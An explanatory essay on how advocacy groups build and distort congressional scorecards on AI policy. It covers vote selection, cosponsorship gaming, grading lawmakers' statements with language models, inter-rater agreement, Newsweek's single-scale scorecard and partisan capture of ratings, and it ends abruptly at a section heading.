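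A rater can use more than one number. The Lugar Center, which rates how often members work across party lines, uses both the number of bills a member cosponsors from the other party and the share of the member's cosponsorships that those bills make up. An AI scorecard could likewise print "73%, 13 acts" for Ames, "100%, 4 acts" for Brandt and "no record" for Cole.

### How the choice of votes distorts a score

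In 1992 the political scientist James Snyder argued, in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings*, that groups make members look more extreme than they are by choosing close votes. Suppose 100 senators are ranked from the strongest supporter of AI rules to the strongest opponent. If ten votes all split the ranking in the middle, the first 50 senators score 100 and the rest score 0, so senators 50 and 51 get opposite scores even though they barely disagree. If the ten measures instead attract 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 supporters, those two senators both score 50, and the other scores spread out in steps of ten.

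One close vote gives a rater more information than one lopsided vote, but ten close votes that divide the chamber at the same point give mostly the same information. A rater who can choose among votes should look for ones that split members at different points, such as 30 to 70 as well as 50 to 50. Herron (2000), in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, made a related criticism of how groups calculate ratings and proposed a statistical correction. Political scientists disagree about how much the distortion in ratings matters, and some calculate that it is small on average.

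Kisaalita (2020), in *Pick Your Poison*, describes a case in which the choice of votes had a substantial effect. The Senate held four roll calls in April 2017 on the way to confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Three Democrats, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, voted with nearly all Republicans on three of them. The American Conservative Union scored only the fourth, a change to the Senate's rules on which senators split entirely along party lines. Its ratings for the year gave Manchin 8% and the other two 0%, and placed all three in a "Coalition of the Radical Left". The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, had 48%, and no senator scored between Manchin and Collins. On NOMINATE, a scale that political scientists compute from the wider roll-call record, Manchin was far closer to Collins than to the most liberal Democrat.

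Kisaalita also drew hundreds of random samples of votes and found that 25 were enough to order members consistently with the full record. Small samples can therefore work if nobody picks the votes to suit a purpose, but there is no large pool of AI votes to sample from. More worryingly, she found no view of education separate from the ordinary left-right scale in the votes scored by the National Education Association, a teachers' union, or in a set of votes strictly about education. A scorecard built from AI roll calls could likewise end up measuring members' positions on that scale.

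### What a cosponsorship shows

AJP Action gives 3 points for a cosponsorship and 2 for a vote, and calls signing a bill "the strongest action a Member can take". A signature may reflect a member's own view better than a vote does, because party leaders control floor votes but a member can sign a bill at any time. However, signing a bill takes little commitment. C4IP at least gives sponsors double credit, while AJP Action gives a sponsor and the fiftieth cosponsor the same 3 points.

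*Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (Kessler and Krehbiel, 1996) tested two explanations of cosponsorship, that members use it as easy publicity with voters and that early cosponsors use it to tell colleagues something about a bill. In the House of 1993 and 1994, members at both ideological extremes were more likely than moderates to sign at the start, and the difference shrank as a bill aged. This pattern fits signals to colleagues better than advertising to voters. For raters, it suggests that the timing of a signature matters, and that an early one is probably better evidence of the member's own position than one added when many others are signing.

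Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer, who study state legislatures, argue that the decision to cosponsor depends on the type of bill and on the party mix of its existing cosponsors. A Republican who doesn't cosponsor an AI bill may object to the other cosponsors rather than the text.

Neither finding shows what members do once a group starts awarding points for signatures, as several groups now do openly. Heritage Action (2026) scores twelve votes and eight cosponsorships, and tells members that they can raise their current scores by signing. Students for Life Action says it scores cosponsorships because Congress holds so few votes on abortion, and in *Pro-Life Generation Report Card Update*, Hawkins sent members the planned list a year before publication. The Chamber said in its letter that it aimed to build momentum for particular bills. If that is the purpose, a rush of late signatures is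 a success, but the score then measures how members respond to pressure and will mislead voters who read it as a guide to conviction.

### Gaming, and what limits it

Members can easily game these scores by signing a few bills. On AJP Action's scale, a returning House member with 11 points has a C. Three cosponsorships add 9 points, for a total of 20, an A. The group supports exactly three House measures on its list, so a member who had signed none of them could go from a C to an A in an afternoon. Under C4IP's 2024 weights, signing one top-class bill would have tripled the score of a member who had 0.5 points from three Congresses.

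Members care about the result. Representative Ben Cline, who had the highest House score in C4IP's first edition, hosts the report on his official website.

Cosponsoring bills that will never move is even safer for members. IPWatchdog's *Congress is Lagging on Innovation Policy; Americans Are Paying the Price* (2026) lists the PREVAIL Act, on challenges to patents, and the RESTORE Patent Rights Act, on court orders against infringers, among the bills that helped raise grades in C4IP's third edition. Both were still in committee in August 2026, according to the tracker from IPO (2026), a trade association for patent owners. Coons wrote the Senate versions and has worked on the subject for years, so he did not get his A+ by gaming the grades. It is harder to tell whether a colleague who cosponsored in March and did nothing else was gaming them.

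Raters have several ways to limit this, each with a weakness.

A cut-off date stops members from earning credit by signing the week before publication, but if they know the date, they sign the week before the cut-off instead. A better rule gives full credit for signatures within, say, 60 days of a bill's introduction and half credit for later ones, which also fits the evidence on timing. The rater should check the list again on publication day, since members can withdraw their names.

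The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How They Voted Methodology* limits how much cosponsorship can add to a member's score. Votes count for 80% of the annual score, compliance with the Chamber's requests on cosponsorship for 10%, and work with the other party for 10%. An AI scorecard can't copy these proportions, because 80% of the grade would rest on at most two votes, but it can still cap cosponsorship at a fixed number of points.

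Keeping some items secret makes a scorecard harder to game, though it is less fair than giving members advance notice. Club for Growth's *2025 Scorecard Methodology* says the group sends alerts before important votes whenever it can, but reserves the right to include any vote or action afterwards.

The most useful remedy is to give harder acts extra weight. Writing a bill takes staff time and puts one member's name on the details. A vote in committee or on a single-question amendment forces members to choose a side. In the House, a discharge petition signed by a majority brings a bill to the floor over the objections of a committee or the leadership. Signatures used to be secret, which let members publicly support a bill while refusing to sign the petition that would bring it to a vote, as the Los Angeles Times (1993) explained. Signatures are now public, so a rater can compare a bill's cosponsors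 with the members who signed its petition and ask any cosponsor who didn't sign to explain why.

Groups can also score conduct that doesn't depend on the legislative calendar. End Citizens United Action Fund (2026), which campaigns against money in politics, counts whether members refuse donations from corporate political committees. Refusing means giving up campaign money, and members of the minority party can do it even when they have no control over which bills get a vote.

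### A sample item list for AI

Trackers make it easy to find AI bills, but a group must still decide which ones to score. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists each bill's sponsor, number of cosponsors, committee and status. It files Senator Mark Warner's Workforce Transparency Act under workforce development, and that bill belongs on a list about jobs. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which Todd Young introduced with Maria Cantwell and others in February, is harder to classify. A group would have to read the text and publish its reasons before counting support for a bill with that title as support for rules on developers.

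The list below is for an imaginary group that wants binding rules for frontier developers and opposes preemption. It draws on the Congress that ends in January 2027.

| Item | Policy | Act counted | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallone's amendment to delete the state-law moratorium | Preemption | Committee vote | +3 or −3, marked as a party-line vote |
| GUARDRAILS Act | Preemption | Sponsor or cosponsor | +3 or +1 |
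| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Frontier regulation | Sponsor or cosponsor | +3 or +1 |
| Hickenlooper's letter to the candidates for Senate majority leader | Frontier regulation | Signature | +1 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier regulation and preemption | Sponsor or cosponsor | Listed without points |
| GAIN AI Act | Export controls | Sponsor or cosponsor | +3 or +1 |
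| GUARD Act | Child safety | Sponsor or cosponsor | +3 or +1 |

Each policy gets its own subtotal, and no member can earn more than 2 points per policy from cosponsorships and letters. Only committee members could vote on Pallone's amendment, so everyone else gets "no opportunity" rather than a zero. Republican senators also get "no opportunity" for the letter, because it concerned a contest among Democrats. The letter came after the November election, too late to inform voters.

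The FRONTIER Act has no points because it combines something the group wants with something it opposes. Lori Trahan's entry would show 3 points on preemption, next to a note on her later support for the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act is missing because it is only an outline, so members can't cosponsor it.

With so few items, many members would have nothing in the frontier regulation column. Marking them "no record" is more honest than giving them a C or a D to fill the table. For many of them, the only public evidence of their views is in speeches, interviews and posts.

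## Grading politicians' statements with language models

Members of Congress talk about AI far more often than they vote on it, but a small group would need months to read everything all 535 of them have said about it. In 2026, at least three projects did most of that reading with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Three projects

The first was Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Roe had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's statements on AI, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the results. Each member received three scores, for how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival), and how far competition with China drives their views.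 The run cost about $300, and Roe released the code, the scoring prompt and the quotations.

The China scale gave 0 to a member who didn't mention China or thought it irrelevant, 50 to one who cited it among other motives, and 100 to one who cited nothing else and treated the race as a serious concern. Members who said nothing about China therefore got the same score as members who considered the argument and rejected it. Roe also averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each. If it gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member got 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66. This makes scores steadier, but a 66 can mean either moderate concern or a statement the model couldn't classify.

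Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members. Among the rest, Roe counted roughly 20 as "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and matters. The published list has 21 names, and Roe described seven of them as focused mainly or only on beating China. One is Brett Guthrie, whose committee kept the state-law moratorium in the 2025 budget bill.

In November, Amram (2026) announced the AI Risk Record, a website that gives members of Congress letter grades, in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Claude drafted all the grades. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade and changed a few, but checked the House grades less thoroughly. An A or B means the member has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. By Amram's count, 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members have one of these grades. Chris Van Hollen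 got an A, partly for writing that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today", and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader he is challenging, got a B. The site also records members' positions on four safety topics, and Amram plans to update it weekly.

While building it, Amram came across a similar project, DConAI, and proposed a merger. DConAI covers more topics and also charts support over time, though Amram thinks its creators have done less human review.

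| | What Washington Says About AGI | AI Risk Record | DConAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Web search | Public statements, including posts on X | Includes posts on X |
| Grader | GPT-4o | Claude, then Amram | Less human review, by Amram's account |
| Output | Three numerical scores | Letter grade and four policy positions | Several topics, charted over time |
| Main count | Roughly 20 members take AGI seriously | 42 senators and 120 House members with an A or B | Not a single count |

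### Why the counts are not a trend

Roe's count of roughly 20 members in January and Amram's count of 162 in November measure different things, so they don't show an eightfold rise. Roe counted members who take AGI seriously, including some who want to build it faster, while Amram counted members who take catastrophe seriously. Narrowing Roe's list to senators with at least some concern about safety leaves five, against Amram's 42. These counts aren't comparable either, because a senator could worry about an AI-designed pandemic without ever mentioning AGI, and so be missing from Roe's list.

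The two projects also searched different places and graded different people. Roe covered the members serving in January. Amram's Senate figure is for the Congress that convenes in January 2027, so it includes newly elected senators and leaves out departing ones.

Some of the increase is probably real. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described lawmakers' alarm in September after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity. To measure the change, someone could collect statements by members who served throughout, using the same sources for both periods, and apply Amram's rubric to each set without showing the grader the dates. Roe's published quotations could be used as a starting point.

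### Statements that the search misses

A grader can only grade the statements that the search finds. *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) had AI agents search the web for biographical facts about 200 US legislators and 200 cabinet politicians from other countries. For the Americans, one of the best agents was correct about roughly 89% of the events it reported, but it found only about 70% of the events on record. The agents left facts out much more often than they made them up. Newer models probably search better, but a politician's attitude to AI is harder to recognize than a career history.

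Gaps of this kind most affect members who have said little. Suppose a search has a 70% chance of finding any given statement, independently of the others. It will find nothing for 30% of members who have spoken once, but for fewer than 3% of those who have spoken three times (0.3³ = 0.027). A "no record" label therefore partly reflects how well the search works. Roe's search found usable quotations for 384 members, while Anusha Mathur's NOTUS survey could sort only 256 five months later.

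It is safer to begin with a complete archive and filter it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) started with 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, searched them for passages on AI and work, and then used a language model to classify the matching passages. Such speeches made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026. A similar archive for Congress, America's Political Pulse, is described in Dartmouth's *New Tool Tracks What Members of Congress Say and Do*. It collects posts, newsletters, press releases and floor speeches from all 535 members every day and goes back to August 2022. A rater who used it could print, for example, "no relevant statement in 2,140 documents". Readers would learn much more from that than from a blank. Interviews and podcasts might still need a separate search.

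### How accurately models grade

The closest test of the method comes from European elections and includes both of Roe's models. In *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, Corti and Siraj (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every sentence of 41 party manifestos from 0 to 5 for its position on environmental protection and climate change. They then compared the average scores for 25 parties with a survey of political scientists. The rank correlations were 0.82 for environmental protection and 0.86 for climate, where 1 would mean an identical order.

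The scores themselves were less accurate. On average, the models rated parties 0.74 points greener than the experts did on environmental protection and 0.83 points greener on climate. Corti and Siraj attribute this mainly to the difference between what parties promise and what they do, though they think the scale may also have contributed. A similar gap in scores would matter for letter grades, because a model could rank senators correctly and still give too many As.

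The models also differed in which sentences they marked as relevant. GPT-4o marked about 4% of them, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. If Roe had chosen a different scoring model, the list of AGI-pilled members might have been much longer or shorter.

Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, found a sharper version of the same weakness when models worked from memory. They asked seven models how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties had put on various issues. When comparing four parties, the models named the one with the most emphasis 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. When placing one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always answering "not a stated priority". Accuracy rose to 96% when the prompt included the correct levels, but this shows only that the models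 could use the scale once they had the answer. A rater still has to check that the models can work out a grade from quotations.

Language models fact-check political claims much better when they are given evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), web search helped some models but hardly helped others, while giving models selected evidence on each claim more than tripled their average score on a standard accuracy measure. A rater should therefore include the senator's words and an example of a statement that earns each grade in the prompt, rather than simply ask the model what grade the senator deserves.

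Human graders make mistakes too. For *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as opposed, neutral or supportive, and all four agreed on only 15. When the model was compared with one student at a time, its label was at least as close to the consensus of the other three in 94% of comparisons. In *Measuring Negative Campaigning across Languages with Large Language Models* (2025), a model coding politicians' tweets reached an agreement score of 0.86, against 0.79 for human coders. But *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports agreement of 0.77 between two people on the stance of sentences about the war in Ukraine, and only 0.62 and 0.58 between the model and each of them. Because performance depends on the task, a project on AI risk has to run its own test.

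### Context, authorship and party labels

Representative Don Beyer appears on Roe's list partly because of a passage that begins, "Many in the industry say, Blah. That's not real." Beyer was describing a view he went on to reject, but a search that saved only those two sentences would make him look like a skeptic. Senator Josh Hawley is listed for the sentence "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist", which is as much about values as about danger. Representative Dave Min said he feared "a revolution on our hands", but he was talking about how people in members' districts might react to AI. A model used to find alarming language could easily count his remark as a warning of catastrophe.

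Sarcasm is hardest to catch in posts that quote someone else. If a member shares an executive's forecast of superintelligence and adds only "What could go wrong?", the meaning depends on the quoted post. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), two people checked how well a model judged the stance of AI-written responses to politicians' posts. The model was right on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 quote posts. The samples are too small to show that quote posts are harder to judge, but an error rate of one in five would be too high to publish grades without review. The grader should see the quoted post and the paragraphs around each statement.

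Many statements aren't in the member's own words. Congressional staff have always written press releases, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that lawmakers and staff now use AI for speeches and news releases. According to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), a large set of textual features can reliably identify AI-written passages. A rater doesn't need to check for them, because members are answerable for whatever goes out under their names. But an unscripted answer in a hearing is better evidence of what a member believes, so each quotation should carry a label such as "press release", "prepared speech", "post" or "unscripted".

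Party labels are a more serious problem. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos, changing only the party named in each. Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive toward immigration, and attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made them 15.9 points less likely. Human coders in the original experiment had reacted only to those two parties, but the center-left and center-right labels also affected the models' answers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but a grader that associates Democrats with concern about AI could still rate the same sentence as a warning from a Democrat and as a passing remark from a Republican.

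The remedy is to delete the politician's name, party and state before grading. This won't hide the source of a famous quotation, but it is better than what Corti and Siraj did, which was to tell the model to ignore these labels. They plan to repeat their test with the labels removed.

The model's own political leanings are harder to correct for. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' preferences on bills with legislators' votes and found most models relatively moderate. But the smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned Democratic and a larger one leaned Republican, so a rater can't assume that a developer's next model will lean the same way as its last. A rater can check for a lean by having models from two companies grade the same anonymous statements and comparing the average grade each model gives each party.

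Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason to use a second model. The company makes Claude and lobbies Congress on AI bills. There is no evidence that this affected the AI Risk Record, but a senator who received a D grade would bring it up.

### Voicing concern and supporting a law

A grade for how concerned a member sounds about AI is weak evidence of how they would vote. Chueri and Törnberg coded speakers' views of how AI would affect work separately from the policies they wanted. Social democrats described AI as a threat about as often as an opportunity, yet mostly favored helping firms and public bodies adopt it. Greens leaned toward seeing AI as a threat, but split evenly between regulating and promoting it.

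Congress shows a similar gap. When Hawley introduced the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Richard Blumenthal was the only cosponsor. A year later, days after the insiders' warnings, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation. A reader who worked in policy commented on Roe's post that politicians can say they are concerned about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it, because they can point to some flaw in each one.

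The opposite error can also occur when a member backs mandatory testing as ordinary consumer protection and never mentions extinction. Raters should therefore print concern and policy in separate columns, and give no policy credit for expressions of concern. Amram's four policy topics are a step in this direction, though the headline counts are based only on the letter grade.

### A procedure that outsiders can check

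The rubric should come first and stay fixed for the whole round of grading. For catastrophic risk, three categories are probably enough:

| Category | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Raises the risk | Says that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control |
| Dismisses the risk | Says that such dangers are unreal or too remote to act on |
| No relevant statement | Has said nothing on the subject, or has discussed only other issues such as jobs, deepfakes or the race with China |

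More categories tend to produce more disagreement. In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two people labeled the sentiment of news items about a measles outbreak. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 with two categories but 0.37 with three, mostly because they couldn't agree where neutral ended and positive began. Graders could disagree in the same way about the line between an A and a B. A rater who wants both grades should define the difference by something countable, such as whether a politician made statements on two dates at least three months apart.

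Every grade needs a quotation, a date, a link and a saved copy of the page. Corti and Siraj required their models to return the phrase on which they based each score. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the linked page. This check catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. Roe checked many of Claude's quotations and found very few errors.

Two graders should then work without seeing each other's answers. Amram changed few of the grades that Claude had drafted, which could mean that Claude was accurate or that the drafts influenced Amram. At least one grader should be a person, because models can share a bias. All three models that Corti and Siraj used rated parties greener than the experts did, so close agreement among the models would not have revealed the bias.

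Simple percentages exaggerate agreement, since two people who guess will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a model each decide whether 100 senators have raised catastrophic risk.

| | Model: yes | Model: no |
|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 30 | 12 |
| Person: no | 8 | 50 |

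The person and the model agree on 80 of the 100 senators, so observed agreement is 0.80. The person's answer is yes for 42% of senators and the model's is yes for 38%. If both answered at random at those rates, both answers would be yes 0.42 × 0.38 = 16% of the time and no 0.58 × 0.62 = 36% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. If two graders both said yes to 2 senators, both said no to 88, and split on the other 10, with each saying yes to 5, they would agree 90% of the time. But they would agree 87% of the time by chance alone, so kappa would be only 0.23. A project could therefore report 90% agreement when few senators believe in AGI, even if its graders hardly agree on which senators those are.

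For a closely related measure, Vallejo Vera and Driggers cite 0.8 as satisfactory and anything below 0.67 as poor. By that standard, the first pair of graders don't agree enough for their grades to be published. They should review their 20 disagreements, rewrite the rule that caused them, and test the revision on different members. Once the rubric works, a person can check a random sample of the House instead of all 435 members. If 6 grades in a sample of 60 are wrong, the error rate for the chamber is probably between 4% and 20%. The project should print that range next to its count.

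### Right of reply and corrections

Members should see their grades before publication. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, Mathur emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Anxious Democratic press staff objected to the label "critical", and Mathur moved a dozen Democrats out of it, including Min. After Min's remark about a revolution, his office sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to its risks, and Mathur reclassified him as mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to say that its boss was very positive.

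These replies lowered the main result, the share of Democrats classed as critical, from close to 70% to nearly 60%, because a dozen members is 9% of the 134 Democrats in the database. Members whose offices didn't answer kept their original labels, so the process favors members with attentive press staff.

A stricter rule would keep the benefit of replies without letting offices choose their own grades. The rater would print the reply next to the grade, and change the grade only if the office showed that a quotation was wrong or out of context, or pointed to a public statement that the rubric should have counted. A new statement written in response would count as new evidence under its own date and wouldn't erase the old one, so readers could still see a real reversal of position.

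A public log should list every grade change, with the old and new grades, the date, the evidence and who asked for it. Weekly updates make this more important, since a grade may change within days of a journalist quoting it. The log should also record the version of the rubric and the exact model used. If either changes, the rater should regrade a sample of old statements before comparing new totals with old ones. Otherwise, differences caused by the new rubric or model could be mistaken for changes in the views of members of Congress.

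## Newsweek's scorecard and the problem of a single scale

In September 2026, Newsweek published an AI Policy Scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"). *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the magazine's launch coverage, says the scorecard covers 537 members and draws on votes, sponsored bills and public statements. (Congress has 535 voting members and six nonvoting delegates.) Each member gets an overall score and scores in five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports an overall score of 3.4 for Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat.

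| Category | Democratic average | Republican average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 1.97 | 3.64 | 1.67 |
| National security | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The party averages were also close in the other three categories. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) calls data centers the one area where party predicted a member's stance. Both articles link to the scorecard, but neither explains how Newsweek weighed a vote against a speech or who assigned the scores.

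The scale measures enthusiasm for AI, which is different from support for safety rules. A member can be excited about AI in medicine and still want the government to test every frontier model. Views on national security are especially hard to place. *Media Monitor* links the high scores in that category to competition with China, but a member may want to win that competition by blocking chip sales. That puts the member at odds with chipmakers, so it isn't obvious which end of the scale they belong at.

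### What an average hides

Suppose a member's overall score is the plain average of the five categories. Here are three invented members:

| Member | Safety | Jobs and economy | Regulation | National security | Data centers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Novak | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Pike | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Mercer opposes data centers and has no strong view on frontier regulation, so Mercer would probably vote for a data-center moratorium. Novak wants strict rules for frontier developers but doesn't much mind where they build, and would probably vote for a bill like the SAFE AI Act. Pike might go either way on both. A voter who looked only at the averages would think all three were the same kind of moderate.

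Newsweek's election coverage had this problem. On November 4, Newsweek argued that data centers had hurt Republicans, but its evidence was the number of defeated incumbents who were "AI boosters". One of them was Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Five days earlier, Rouhandeh had described Husted's record on data centers as mixed, with a score of 3.2, although AI-skeptic groups had spent more against him than against any other candidate. Husted's overall score may well be higher, but it can't show what voters thought of his position on data centers.

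The same article says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40%. Newsweek seems to have reached 60% by counting Darline Graham of South Carolina as a third, because she had received more money from pro-AI groups than anyone else. It had sensibly not scored her, since she joined the Senate only in July. Donations to a candidate aren't the same kind of evidence as votes, bills and statements, and a rater who leaves a member unscored shouldn't later fill the gap with a different kind of evidence.

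In the House, 13 of the 15 defeated Republicans were boosters. This figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans are boosters, most who lose in a bad year for the party will be boosters too, whatever voters think of AI.

### When one score is enough

A single score works when members' positions on the separate policies tend to go together. A standard check is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistently several scores measure one underlying thing:

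α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of categories and r is the average correlation between them. With five categories, alpha is 0.88 if the average correlation is 0.6 and 0.56 if it is 0.2. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.7 before they add scores together.

A rater should run this check separately for Democrats and Republicans. If Democrats are more skeptical than Republicans about both data centers and job losses, the two categories will correlate across Congress even if they are unrelated within each party. An overall score might then pass the check for Congress as a whole but fail it within both parties.

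One score is also enough for a rating with a narrow subject, such as preemption alone. For anything called "AI policy", separate scores are better, because the positions often diverge and readers care about different policies. A group can still publish an overall score if it prints the weights, so that a reader who cares only about frontier regulation can ignore the rest. C4IP's intellectual property scorecard gives each member one grade but has a separate chapter on how the results differ between patents and copyright.

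Separate scores have a drawback. There are few AI votes, so dividing them among five columns may leave one item, or none, in each. But the overall score is based on the same limited evidence, and an empty column at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

### Why Newsweek and NOTUS disagree

Newsweek described its results as largely mixed across party lines. Three months earlier, Anusha Mathur's survey for NOTUS had led to nearly the opposite conclusion, that views in Congress "now largely track party lines". Some members may have changed their minds between June and September, when warnings from inside Anthropic alarmed Congress. But differences in method alone could explain the two results.

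The choice of items matters most. Mathur usually classed members as critical if they had sponsored a measure for more safeguards, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. Mathur's example of a positive member is Senator Mike Lee, who argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure. The GUARDRAILS Act would repeal a Republican president's order, so a Republican who dislikes AI companies has a strong reason not to sponsor it. Republicans also tend to want easier permits for pipelines and power plants. Both items therefore measure party loyalty as well as views on AI.

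Suppose a rater has six possible items. On three of them, 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans take the skeptical side. On the other three, 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans do.

| Items the rater chooses | Democrats on the skeptical side | Republicans on the skeptical side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three party-line items | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| The three cross-party items | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
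| All six | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

A scorecard can make the same members, with the same views, look bitterly divided or nearly united, depending on which items it includes. It might list party-line items, such as the GUARDRAILS Act, roll call 145 and the Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill, or cross-party ones, such as chip export controls and chatbot rules for children. Someone could defend either list as a fair selection of AI policy.

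The way a scorecard treats members who have said little about AI also affects the party averages. Mathur left out about half of Congress for lack of material, while Newsweek scored almost everyone. Suppose half of each party has clear views, with averages of 4 for Republicans and 2 for Democrats. If the rater gives everyone else a 3 for lack of evidence, the gap between the parties shrinks from 2 points to 1. Newsweek doesn't explain in its articles how it scored long-serving members who have said little about AI.

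Finally, averages make the gap between the parties look smaller than percentages do. Mathur classed nearly 70% of Republicans in the NOTUS survey as positive and nearly 60% of Democrats as critical. If a positive member counts as 4, a mixed one as 3 and a critical one as 2, and 14% of each party holds the minority view, Republicans average about 3.6 and Democrats about 2.5. That gap is smaller than the one Newsweek found on data centers. The two surveys' results probably differ less than their headlines suggest.

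Neither a party average nor a single scale captures divisions within the parties well, either. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. In one, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would try to curb the big technology companies and slow AI development. In the other, pragmatists from both parties would push for faster adoption. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri belongs to the populists even on data centers, where the parties are furthest apart. He introduced the GRID Act with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to make data centers supply their own power, and in November he urged fellow Republicans to back a moratorium on building them, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A Missouri voter could not infer his position from the Republican average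 of 3.64.

### How ratings became tied to parties

A party has captured a rating when the group behind it chooses items, sets grades or gives out rewards in ways that help that party. The group may do this unintentionally, because it works with one party's staff every day and hears about that party's bills first.

In some of the best-known American ratings, however, the political purpose was deliberate. Charnock (2018), in *More Than a Score*, used the archives of two groups that issued them, the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the conservative Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA). Political scientists have long used the groups' scores to show that the parties were moving apart, but Charnock argues that the groups designed the scores to push them apart. Both groups helped highly rated incumbents campaign, but the ADA favored liberal Democrats over Republicans, and the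 ACA came to prefer conservative Republicans. They also used low scores to single out and discourage members of Congress who didn't fit their party's ideology.

The ADA and ACA also helped replace detailed tables of votes with a single percentage. Other raters preferred the tables. In the early 1950s, a union political committee's research director wrote that the most useful voting records listed as many votes as possible and fully explained what each one meant. A percentage was easier for newspapers to print, but it left out the explanations that let readers disagree with the group's choices.

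Charnock's notes include an early example of grades that didn't match members' votes. In 1938, Labor's Non-Partisan League gave an A to some members who had sided with it on only six of twelve votes, and a D to some who had sided with it on seven. The League cared most about one bill on wages and hours, and also considered members' committee posts and how vulnerable they were at the next election. These were sensible grounds for deciding where to campaign, but a reader would have taken the grades for a summary of members' votes.

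Party leaders' control of the agenda can tilt a scorecard even when the group compiling it tries to be fair. In 1947 the ADA acknowledged that its record "makes the Democratic party look better than it really is", because several progressive issues likely to be divisive never came to a vote. Groups that rate candidates on AI policy have the same problem whenever leaders keep a bill off the floor because it would split their party.

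Single-issue ratings have since become much more partisan. Smith and Yanez Ruiz (2015), in *Single-Dimension Senatorial Scorecards*, compared nine groups' ratings of senators from 2007 to 2012 and found that party accounted for almost all the variation. The correlation between the League of Conservation Voters' scores and NOMINATE, a scale of ideology based on the wider roll-call record, rose from 0.65 in the Senate of 1979 and 1980 to 0.92 in 2007 to 2012. The variation the two measures share (the correlation squared) rose from 42% to 85%, so the environmental scores came to add little information beyond a senator's general ideology.

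Groups have reasons to go along with this. In Grossmann (2025), *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, the political scientist Jesse Crosson explains that groups increasingly take positions outside their own field to unite their party's coalition. *Polarizing Pluralism* argues that as the parties compete more closely for power, each gives more access to groups that show loyalty, and those groups lose credibility with the other party. That would be a bad trade for an AI safety group. Democrats will control both chambers in January, but a frontier AI bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

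### Testing a rating for party capture

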